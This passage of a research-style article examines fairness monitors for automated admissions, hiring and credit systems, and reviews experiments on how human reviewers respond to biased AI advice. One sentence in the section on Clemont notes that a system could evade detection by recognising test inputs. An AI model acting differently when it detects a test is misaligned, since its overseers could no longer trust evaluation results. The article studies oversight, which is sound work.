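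| Census income | 48,800 | 0.1% | 23.2% | 1.21 ms |
| COMPAS | 6,200 | 1.8% | 55.4% | 0.49 ms |

The speed is impressive for tests run on a personal laptop. At a thousandth of a second per query, FairnessMonitor would need three seconds for its 3,000 rounds. But the last COMPAS model set off about 3,400 alarms, more than one for every two defendants. No reviewer could look into all of them, and it would make more sense to stop using the model. Fair training generally reduced the number of violations but didn't always eliminate them.

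### Real people, but only if they apply

Every alarm from Clemont involves two real people, so a reviewer can't dismiss the comparison on the grounds that one of them could never exist. A system also can't escape detection by recognising test inputs, because Clemont uses none. An alarm proves that the system violates the contract, but Gupta and colleagues point out that a system can also violate it without triggering an alarm. It may be unfair to many possible pairs of people, and Clemont won't detect this if no such pair has applied.

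Clemont might find nobody to compare with Alexa, the PhD applicant whose university P seems to penalise. Suppose it counts applicants as similar if they are within two places in the university ranking, 0.1 grade points and two percentage points on the test. At most 75 of the roughly 2.1 million possible files are that close to hers. If the other 4,095 applicants were spread evenly over all possible files, only about 14 percent of applicants would have even one similar person in the pool. Real applicants cluster around common results, so most would have a better chance, but someone with an unusual record may still have no match. FairnessMonitor can make up Syntbad for comparison as soon as Alexa applies.

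Clemont also flags a pair only when the second person arrives. If applicants arrive in random order, the one with the worse outcome comes first in about half of the pairs, and may have been rejected months before the flag. A university with an application deadline can avoid this by running Clemont on the whole pool before it sends any letters. A bank that decides on loans as requests come in can't do that, though it could reopen the earlier case.

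Another drawback is that Clemont has to keep every applicant's file, including personal data, for as long as it might need the file for a comparison. A monitor of group fairness can discard the individual decisions and keep only a few totals.

### A rule about groups

Users of FairMon, a group fairness monitor from Saarbrücken, write their own rules about rates, and the program plots those rates over time.

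One rule compares COMPAS's true positive rate across groups. For each group, this is the share of people who reoffended within two years whom COMPAS had rated high-risk, which here means a score above 6. FairMon issues a warning if the highest and lowest rates differ by more than 10 percentage points. If COMPAS had rated 60 of 100 reoffenders in one group high-risk and 45 of 100 in another, the 15-point gap would trigger a warning. Baumeister and colleagues cite COMPAS as a prominent example of a system whose true and false positive rates differ greatly between Black and white Americans. The rule took 30 lines in their earlier monitoring language and takes 13 in FairMon, so an overseer can more easily check that it measures what she wants.

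Rates based on few cases can change sharply with each new case. The older version of the rule therefore started every group with 100 imaginary reoffenders, 50 of them rated high-risk. The first real case then moved the rate from 50 percent to 50.5 or 49.5, instead of to 100 or 0. This prevents false alarms at the start but delays correct ones. If the true rates were 60 and 40 percent, the calculated gap would pass 10 points only after more than 100 real reoffenders in each group.

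FairMon can calculate a rate over the whole history or over a recent period, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a hiring system makes 9,000 decisions, half of them about women, and invites 40 percent of each sex. Then an update cuts the women's rate to 20 percent. After another 1,000 decisions, the women's rate over the whole history is still 38 percent, only 2 points below the men's. Over just those 1,000 decisions, the gap is the full 20 points. With a limit of 10 points, a monitor that used the whole history would not flag the gap until about 9,000 decisions after the update.

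Calculating the true positive rate requires knowing how people turned out, which is another drawback in hiring and admissions. An employer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. Without that information, FairMon can compare only the rates at which groups get the favorable decision, and a gap in those rates may have a legitimate reason.

Baumeister and colleagues also applied FairMon to a public European Union database in which large platforms must report their moderation decisions. They looked at the share of the Google Play Store's moderation decisions that were automated in December 2025. For Italian and English, the share was above 90 percent all month. For German, it fluctuated, often falling below 80 percent and coming close to 100 percent at weekends. Baumeister and colleagues suspect that the store has too few moderators who are fluent in some languages.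 The weekend pattern would also fit a German-speaking team that works Monday to Friday.

Someone reviewing a single German post could hardly have noticed this. But the figures don't show that any decision was wrong, or whether having more human moderators helped or hurt German speakers. Finding that out would require comparing individual decisions.

### When every pair passes and a group still loses

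A group can be at a disadvantage even if no comparison between two applicants breaks the contract. Imagine a university that admits people on the mark from an entrance exam. The scoring system simply returns the mark as the score, and everyone with at least 60 gets in. Everyone in group A has taken an expensive preparation course, which adds 10 marks without making anyone a better student. Nobody in group B could afford it. Apart from that, the two groups are equally able:

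| Mark without the course | Group A's mark | Group A's result | Group B's mark | Group B's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | Admitted | 50 | Rejected |
| 55 | 65 | Admitted | 55 | Rejected |
| 60 | 70 | Admitted | 60 | Admitted |
| 65 | 75 | Admitted | 65 | Admitted |
| 70 | 80 | Admitted | 70 | Admitted |

Suppose the fairness contract allows a score gap of up to twice the difference in marks. The actual score gap always equals the difference in marks, so no two applicants, real or made up, can violate the contract, and a search would find nothing. Clemont wouldn't raise an alarm either if it allowed a score gap of 10 between applicants within 5 marks of each other. Yet the university admits all of group A and only three of the five applicants in group B, and FairMon would show this gap of 40 percentage points.

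The two people in each row are equally able, so a gap between their scores ought to cause concern. But under the contract, they are 10 marks apart, so their scores are allowed to differ. If the file recorded who had taken the course, the university could write a better distance function that subtracts 10 marks from those who had. The two people in each row would then be 0 apart with a score gap of 10, and all five pairs would be violations. Someone has to know about the course and how many marks it adds to write that function.

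Biewer and colleagues distinguish five places where unfairness can enter: the world, the input data, the system, the reading of the output, and the decision. At this university, it could look like this:

| Place | Possible unfairness |
|---|---|
| World | Families in group B can't afford the course |
| Input data | The exam marks make group A look more able than group B |
| System | The score drops sharply at one particular mark |
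| Reading of the output | The reviewer thinks that a score of 60 means a 60 percent chance of graduating |
| Decision | The reviewer makes exceptions only for applicants from schools she knows |

A falsification search covers only the system, because it takes the files as they are and ends before the reviewer reads anything. In the example, the system does not violate the contract, and replacing it with another model that uses the same marks might well change nothing.

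FairMon can pick up the effects of all five if it tracks the reviewer's final decisions instead of the scores. A gap doesn't show where the unfairness came from, but the university can narrow this down by comparing the groups at each stage. Here the average mark and the average score are both 70 in group A and 60 in group B, so the system adds nothing to the difference. If the scores were further apart than the marks, the university should examine the system. If the reviewer rejected more people from group B than their scores would suggest, it should examine her decisions. Comparing stages can't show whether the marks reflect a real difference in ability. The university would need outside evidence for that, such as how students from the two groups do after they enrol.

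### Counting warnings by group

Suppose a university logs FairnessMonitor's results, as Biewer and colleagues suggested, and finds violations for 12 of 400 applicants from one group (3 percent) and 37 of the other 3,696 applicants (1 percent). If both groups had the same underlying rate, 12 or more violations in the smaller group would happen by chance less than once in 200 times, so the university should look into the difference.

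The log also needs to record which of the two scores was higher. Alexa's counterpart had a better score, while Eugene's had a worse one. A simple count of violations treats these cases the same, even though twelve like Alexa's would suggest that the system penalises the group and twelve like Eugene's would suggest that it favours the group. Comparing groups also assumes that the search works equally well for everyone. If one group's violations are harder to find, its rate will look too low. The log would be empty in the example with the preparation course.

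### How many scores one person could get

Reviewers can also get more out of single findings by ranking them by severity. A discriminatory pair shows that two versions of a file get different results, but there may be many more versions. In *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) divide the range of scores from 0 to 1 into 20 bands, each 0.05 wide. They take one file, try the possible values of its protected attributes, and count how many bands the scores fall into. If six versions of a file score 0.12, 0.14, 0.31, 0.33, 0.58 and 0.81, the count is four. They call such a set of diverging results a discrimination cluster.

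A count of two bands may mean very little, because scores of 0.149 and 0.151 fall into different bands. High counts are more serious. If the scores fall into 19 bands, the highest and lowest must be at least 0.85 apart, even though only the protected attributes differ.

The program HyFair first uses a solver to find a discriminatory pair or prove that none exists. If the solver finds a pair, a guided search starts from it and tries to raise the count, using the same kind of acceptance rule as the car tests. On one network that predicts income, HyFair found an average of 2,245 discriminatory files per run, but only about four reached the highest count, 19. A developer could review those first.

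Across the 18 networks in this test, the highest counts ranged from 6 to 20. In six of the twelve income networks, the search found a file whose score could fall into any of the 20 bands. An unguided random walk reached counts at least as high in 12 of the 18 networks, so the guidance helped less than one might expect. The solver had already supplied both searches with discriminatory files, and finding those is probably the harder part.

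To describe where the worst cases occur, HyFair tries thousands of files near one of them and fits a decision tree that separates those with the highest counts from the rest. The tree yields conditions such as working at most 64 hours a week and having capital gains of no more than $11,000. Akash and colleagues also retrained the networks on the discriminatory files. This often reduced the number of violations but raised the highest count, which a developer who checked only the number of violations would have missed.

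### Rules instead of lists

Remi, the tool that adjusts the rest of a file when it changes a protected attribute, uses a decision tree to produce rules about who is affected. The tree predicts whether a pair is fair or unfair, and each branch that leads to unfair pairs becomes a rule.

In their later work on Remi, Akash and colleagues tested this on a simplified program for predicting reoffending. Changing the defendant's sex changed the prediction in 206 of 6,908 COMPAS records. One rule covered all 206: the defendant was 20 or younger and had at most three prior offences. This matched the program's actual logic. A reviewer who received 206 separate warnings might eventually have noticed the pattern, but the rule is much easier to understand and act on.

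Remi could also expose the problem with the preparation course if someone specified that belonging to group A adds 10 marks. It would then compare an applicant from group B with a mark of 55 to a version from group A with 65, and only the version from group A would get in. The same would happen with the applicant who has a mark of 50. This is an advantage over FairnessMonitor, but it depends on the same knowledge that the university would need for a better distance function.

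Using the rules to withhold decisions can create a lot of extra work. In the small hiring program where ethnicity affects college rank, the rules withheld all but 2 of the 2,250 discriminatory decisions. They also withheld 2,670 decisions that were not discriminatory, so more than half of the cases sent to a reviewer would have been harmless.

The rules are also much less tidy for neural networks. For each of the twelve income networks, Remi produced more than 430 rules, averaging 14 to 19 conditions each. Each network's rules together covered between 41 and 84 percent of the discriminatory files that ExpGA had found. That is too many rules to read in full, but the broadest ones were often short, so a developer could learn a good deal from the first few. In one network, a single rule with two conditions covered 58 percent of the discriminatory files.

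## What reviewers do with a warning: experiments in hiring, lending and parole

A warning about an unfair score helps the applicant only if the reviewer corrects the score. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) cautions that adding a person to an automated process doesn't ensure better outcomes. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports that training reviewers, or showing them how confident a system is, has helped only inconsistently. The paper also notes the irony that employers often buy such systems because they expect them to decide better than people, and then rely on people to catch the mistakes.

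No published experiment seems to have tested FairnessMonitor. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who made decisions with the help of a biased system, sometimes after researchers had told them about the bias.

### Biased advice with the bias on the screen

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest of these experiments, which researchers at the European Commission ran in 2023. To create a pool of applicants, they asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well at the sums, as a stand-in for hiring, and who would repay a lot, as a stand-in for lending. The "fair" models ignored sex and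 nationality, while the "generic" models used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. They earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Of these, 460 professionals decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one.

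The researchers warned the last group that the model took sex and nationality into account, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, for example with two plus signs for a man and two minus signs for a woman. Anyone who objected could have ignored that line and judged the applicants on the rest.

The professionals followed the generic models as often as the fair ones. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. But the models still changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With a fair model this preference disappeared, and with a generic model they favoured men. The generic models also led to discrimination against Italians.

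Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a system's advice even when it is good. The opposite is automation bias, which means following a system too readily. These professionals were as sceptical of the fair advice as of the unfair advice, so their scepticism gave no particular protection against bias.

Money may be part of the explanation. Following either kind of model would have earned most participants significantly more than their own choices did. In interviews and workshops afterwards, 13 of them discussed how they had decided. They put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. A reviewer whose employer rewards good hires or repaid loans could face the same conflict, and a warning alone wouldn't resolve it.

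### When the candidates are equally good

Advice had a much stronger effect in an American experiment. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people up to four tasks each and obtained 1,526 usable results. In each task, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two of the candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to favour one racial group.

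The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. The table shows how likely participants were to choose two white candidates instead of one.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% | 54% |
| Only the white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only the non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

In other tasks, the researchers gave the recommendations a milder bias, modelled on that of three real language models. Participants in these tasks chose white candidates about as often as the AI recommended them.

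Rating the AI's recommendations as poor did little to stop people from following them. Among people who gave that rating, the probability of favouring white candidates for high-status jobs still fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-white candidates.

These effects are probably close to the largest that biased advice can have. Participants could follow the AI without choosing a weaker candidate, because the qualified candidates were equally good. In the Commission's experiment, the applicants differed in education, income and interview results, which may be why the advice had less influence. The researchers also gave the American participants no warning, telling them only that the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and made decisions more efficient.

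Some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before they read the CVs, and others took it afterwards. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first could increase how often participants selected candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job by 13 percent. But none of the direct comparisons between the two orders was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for giving reviewers a short bias exercise before they start.

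A study of real recruiters is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 searches for job candidates over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an AI system recommends 100 candidates. Recruiters can start with this list or skip it and search the database themselves. The researchers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so that a ratio of 1 means parity:

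| How candidates were selected | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Top AI recommendations, with no human involved | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.85 |

The recruiters decided when to use the list, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from the kinds of jobs involved. A comparison within the same jobs is more convincing. When recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.71 for the top recommendations and 0.79 for the candidates they contacted from it. Jobindex hides names, photos and sex in its search results, so recruiters probably weren't deliberately evening out the numbers. Kaya and Bogers think closer scrutiny helped, since the ratio was higher for candidates whose full CV the recruiters opened than for those whose summary they only saw, and higher still for those they contacted.

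This shows that people can make a biased system's results more equal in ordinary work, at least when they have time to read and can look beyond the system's suggestions. Because it is a measure of group fairness, it doesn't show whether the recruiters corrected any particular unfair recommendation.

### Explaining the bias

None of these studies compared biased advice with and without an explanation of the bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) came closer to doing so. In that study, 48 Americans without legal expertise decided whether to grant parole to people whose records came from the COMPAS data. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias.

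The study used no real AI. The researchers assigned the recommendations so that favourable ones were equally common among people who later reoffended and people who didn't, among Black and white people, and among men and women. They generated the bias charts at random, so participants couldn't learn anything from a chart about the person they were judging or whether the recommendation was right.

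The researchers calculated how much each participant's accuracy differed between groups. The first two rows of the table show the average differences in percentage points. The last row shows the average difference expected by chance from someone who judges every group equally well and is right 60 percent of the time, roughly the participants' accuracy.

| Difference in accuracy | Alone, 8 decisions | With advice, 16 decisions | With advice and chart, 32 decisions |
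|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white candidates | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Men and women | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Expected by chance | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations significantly reduced bias compared with unaided decisions, and were marginally better than balanced advice without a chart. But the unequal numbers of decisions are a serious problem. Someone who makes eight decisions judges four Black and four white candidates, so one extra mistake about either group changes the difference by 25 points. With 32 decisions, it changes the difference by only about 6. The researchers report that the unequal numbers had no significant effect when they simulated the design beforehand. That seems doubtful, because the differences expected by chance fall almost as steeply as the measured ones and are slightly higher throughout. The results would look much the same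 if the participants had been unbiased and the charts had had no effect.

The charts had little effect on how often people followed the AI. Participants agreed with 58.9 percent of the recommendations without a chart and 56.6 percent with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also found the version with charts harder to use. They answered correctly 65 percent of the time when asked how much bias a chart showed, and 60 percent of the time when asked which group the bias harmed.

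Human resources employees and job seekers also had trouble understanding the fairness dashboard that Verheyden and colleagues tested on them, although 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the most disadvantaged group. Participants' confidence had a correlation of only 0.26 with their test results, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.51 with their previous familiarity with fairness measures. An employer who picked reviewers for their confidence would therefore be selecting more for familiarity with such measures than for understanding of the dashboard.

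The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers, and their years of experience made no difference. The strongest predictor of finding the disadvantaged group was the time people spent on the tasks. Verheyden and colleagues recommend building short comprehension questions into such tools. For FairnessMonitor, one could ask what would happen to the normalised fairness score if the applicant and the counterpart had the same score. (It would rise to 1.)

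### Telling scores apart and raising the alarm

A reviewer can fail because she can't tell fair scores from unfair ones, or because she is too reluctant or too ready to object. Langer and colleagues separate these problems with signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study tasks such as spotting aircraft on a radar screen. The ability to tell fair scores from unfair ones is called sensitivity, and the readiness to object is called response bias, which has nothing to do with prejudice.

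Both follow from two rates. The hit rate $H$ is the share of unfair scores that someone flags, and the false alarm rate $F$ is the share of fair scores that she flags. A common measure of sensitivity is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who flags fair and unfair scores equally often has a sensitivity of zero, whether she flags nearly everything or almost nothing.

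Suppose a university has 1,000 applicants, and 10 of them have unfair scores. A monitor flags 8 of these 10, but also 40 of the 990 fair scores. Its hit rate is 80 percent and its false alarm rate is 4 percent, so its sensitivity (d′) is about 2.6, which is quite good. Yet only 8 of its 48 flags, or one in six, are right, because fair scores are so much more common that the 4 percent flagged by mistake outnumber the unfair ones.

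With FairnessMonitor, each of the 40 wrong flags could be a real violation of the contract rather than an error in the search. The flag would still be wrong if something justified the difference in scores or if the counterpart could never exist.

The university could make the monitor stricter, for instance by showing only the largest violations. If its sensitivity stayed the same, the results would look like this:

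| Setting | Unfair scores flagged | Fair scores flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 of 10 | 5 of 990 | 1 in 2 |
| Original | 8 of 10 | 40 of 990 | 1 in 6 |
| Lenient | 9 of 10 | 95 of 990 | about 1 in 12 |

A stricter setting saves the reviewer work but leaves more applicants with unfair scores. To get fewer false alarms without missing more unfair scores, the university would need a better fairness contract or a better search.

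The outcome also depends on the reviewer. If she accepts all 48 flags in the original setting, she corrects 8 unfair scores and wrongly changes 40 fair ones. She would be right 83 percent of the time if she dismissed every flag, but the 8 unfair scores would stay uncorrected. A manager who judged her only by how often she was right about a flag would therefore reward her for ignoring the monitor.

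Suppose instead that she recognises 6 of the 8 unfair scores and accepts 10 of the 40 false alarms. She then changes 16 scores, 6 of them correctly. Four applicants keep an unfair score. She dismissed the warnings for two of them, and the monitor never flagged the other two, so she may have no reason to look at those.

A general warning that a system discriminates can make reviewers more willing to object, but it doesn't help them tell which scores are wrong. In the Commission's experiment, the warning doesn't seem to have made reviewers more willing to object, although the screen showed how sex and nationality had affected each grade. None of the experiments measured how well people could recognise an unfair score, because that requires cases where the researchers know which scores are unfair. In the American hiring study, the qualified candidates were all equally good, and the parole data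 recorded who reoffended but not whom the system had treated unfairly.

### One applicant and one counterpart

P's score may influence Unica, the imaginary admissions officer, even if she thinks P is unreliable, just as the AI's advice influenced the Americans who had rated it as poor. One precaution would be to show her the applicant's and the counterpart's files without their scores, ask her how far apart the scores should be, and only then reveal them. Nobody seems to have tested this with a fairness monitor.

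The reviewer also needs time and the power to act. Gaube and colleagues list five conditions for effective oversight: the relevant information is available, the reviewer notices it, she interprets it correctly, she is able to intervene, and a suitable intervention is feasible. FairnessMonitor helps with only the first two, and only when the search finds a violation. The professionals in the Commission's experiment had the information on their screens and were free to ignore the advice, so their difficulty was in deciding what the information meant and whether to act on it.

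An employer can also weaken oversight by how it organises the work. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. When they applied their framework to a hiring process with two official overseers, they saw a risk that the two would share responsibility in a way that meant neither might take it. A university with two people like Unica should therefore decide who handles each warning.

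The size of these effects doesn't carry over to Unica's task. The Americans who followed biased advice up to 90 percent of the time were choosing between equally good candidates, and nobody had told them that anything was wrong. Unica, by contrast, has to decide whether anything justifies the difference between Alexa's score and that of her counterpart, Syntbad. The pair gives her specific evidence about Alexa, which could be much more useful than a general statement that P is biased.

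It could also mislead her in a new way if she assumes the counterpart's score is correct. She might admit Alexa because Syntbad would have passed, even if his score is the one that is too high. We can't tell how often this would happen from the experiments with general warnings or from the dashboard study, where participants looked for patterns across groups.

Biewer and colleagues expect warnings to have two psychological benefits, though they say these expectations need testing. The first is situation awareness, which means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A warning would at least prompt Unica to check a case, and with experience she might learn to predict where P goes wrong. The second is warranted trust, which means that she relies on P only when it works well.

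There is some evidence that the Danish recruiters learned from experience. Among those who used the AI's list, the ratio of women's to men's chances rose over the 27 months, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters were learning the system's strengths and weaknesses. But the AI's recommendations also became more equal over the same period, although nobody had retrained the model. A change in the pool of candidates could explain part of the improvement.

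The group also makes the ethical claim that, with the monitor, Unica plays a significant part in the decision and is no longer a "mere button-pusher". That is plausible for the cases she investigates, but the contract determines which cases those are, and someone else may have written it. Biewer and colleagues accept this and argue that developers, and authorities who can enforce good contracts, also have moral duties.

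To learn whether the monitor works, researchers would have to mix unfair scores with justified score differences, give every participant the same number of cases, and count both hits and false alarms. A third group could see counterparts whose scores don't violate the contract. If that group changed as many decisions as the group shown violations, the warnings would be making people suspicious without helping them judge.

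### What the AI Act requires

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) explain in *Better together?* that the EU's AI Act divides oversight among three parties. The provider, which develops or sells a high-risk system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider also identifies the technical measures for this and either builds them in or leaves the deployer to implement them. The deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, such as Unica's university, must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard it where necessary and stop the system.

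These duties don't apply yet. They were originally due to apply to hiring, admissions and credit scoring on August 2, 2026. The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new date is December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including these three, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

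The Act doesn't specify what overseers must look for, and its binding text doesn't define fairness. Corrêa and colleagues argue that oversight should still cover discrimination, because the stated purpose of oversight includes protecting fundamental rights. They also criticise the Act for leaving the choice of technical measures mainly to the provider, which may know little about how its customers use the system, without requiring them to cooperate from the start. This would be a particular problem for a fairness contract, because even a supplier that knows how its model works needs the university to explain which differences between applicants matter for its PhD programme.

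The EU's Court of Justice has set a precedent for giving reviewers more guidance. In a case about screening airline passengers, it ruled that member states must give clear and precise rules to the officials who review automated results. The professionals in the Commission's experiment asked for much the same thing.

Biewer and colleagues wrote their legal assessment while the Act was still a draft. They claim that the law requires measures like their monitor if nothing else can make human oversight effective, and their reasoning is appealing. If the law requires Unica to be able to recognise a faulty score, and she can't do so without comparing it with others, then someone has to provide the comparison.

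The best counter-argument is that the condition would be very hard to meet. The Act requires measures proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and context, and allows different ones. A provider could choose a model simple enough for the reviewer to check by hand, test every change of a protected attribute, or remove unjustified jumps in the scores before selling the system. No one has shown that the monitor itself is effective, either. A regulator could still reasonably decide that a reviewer who sees only a file and a score can't oversee the system, and require some means of comparison, such as FairnessMonitor.
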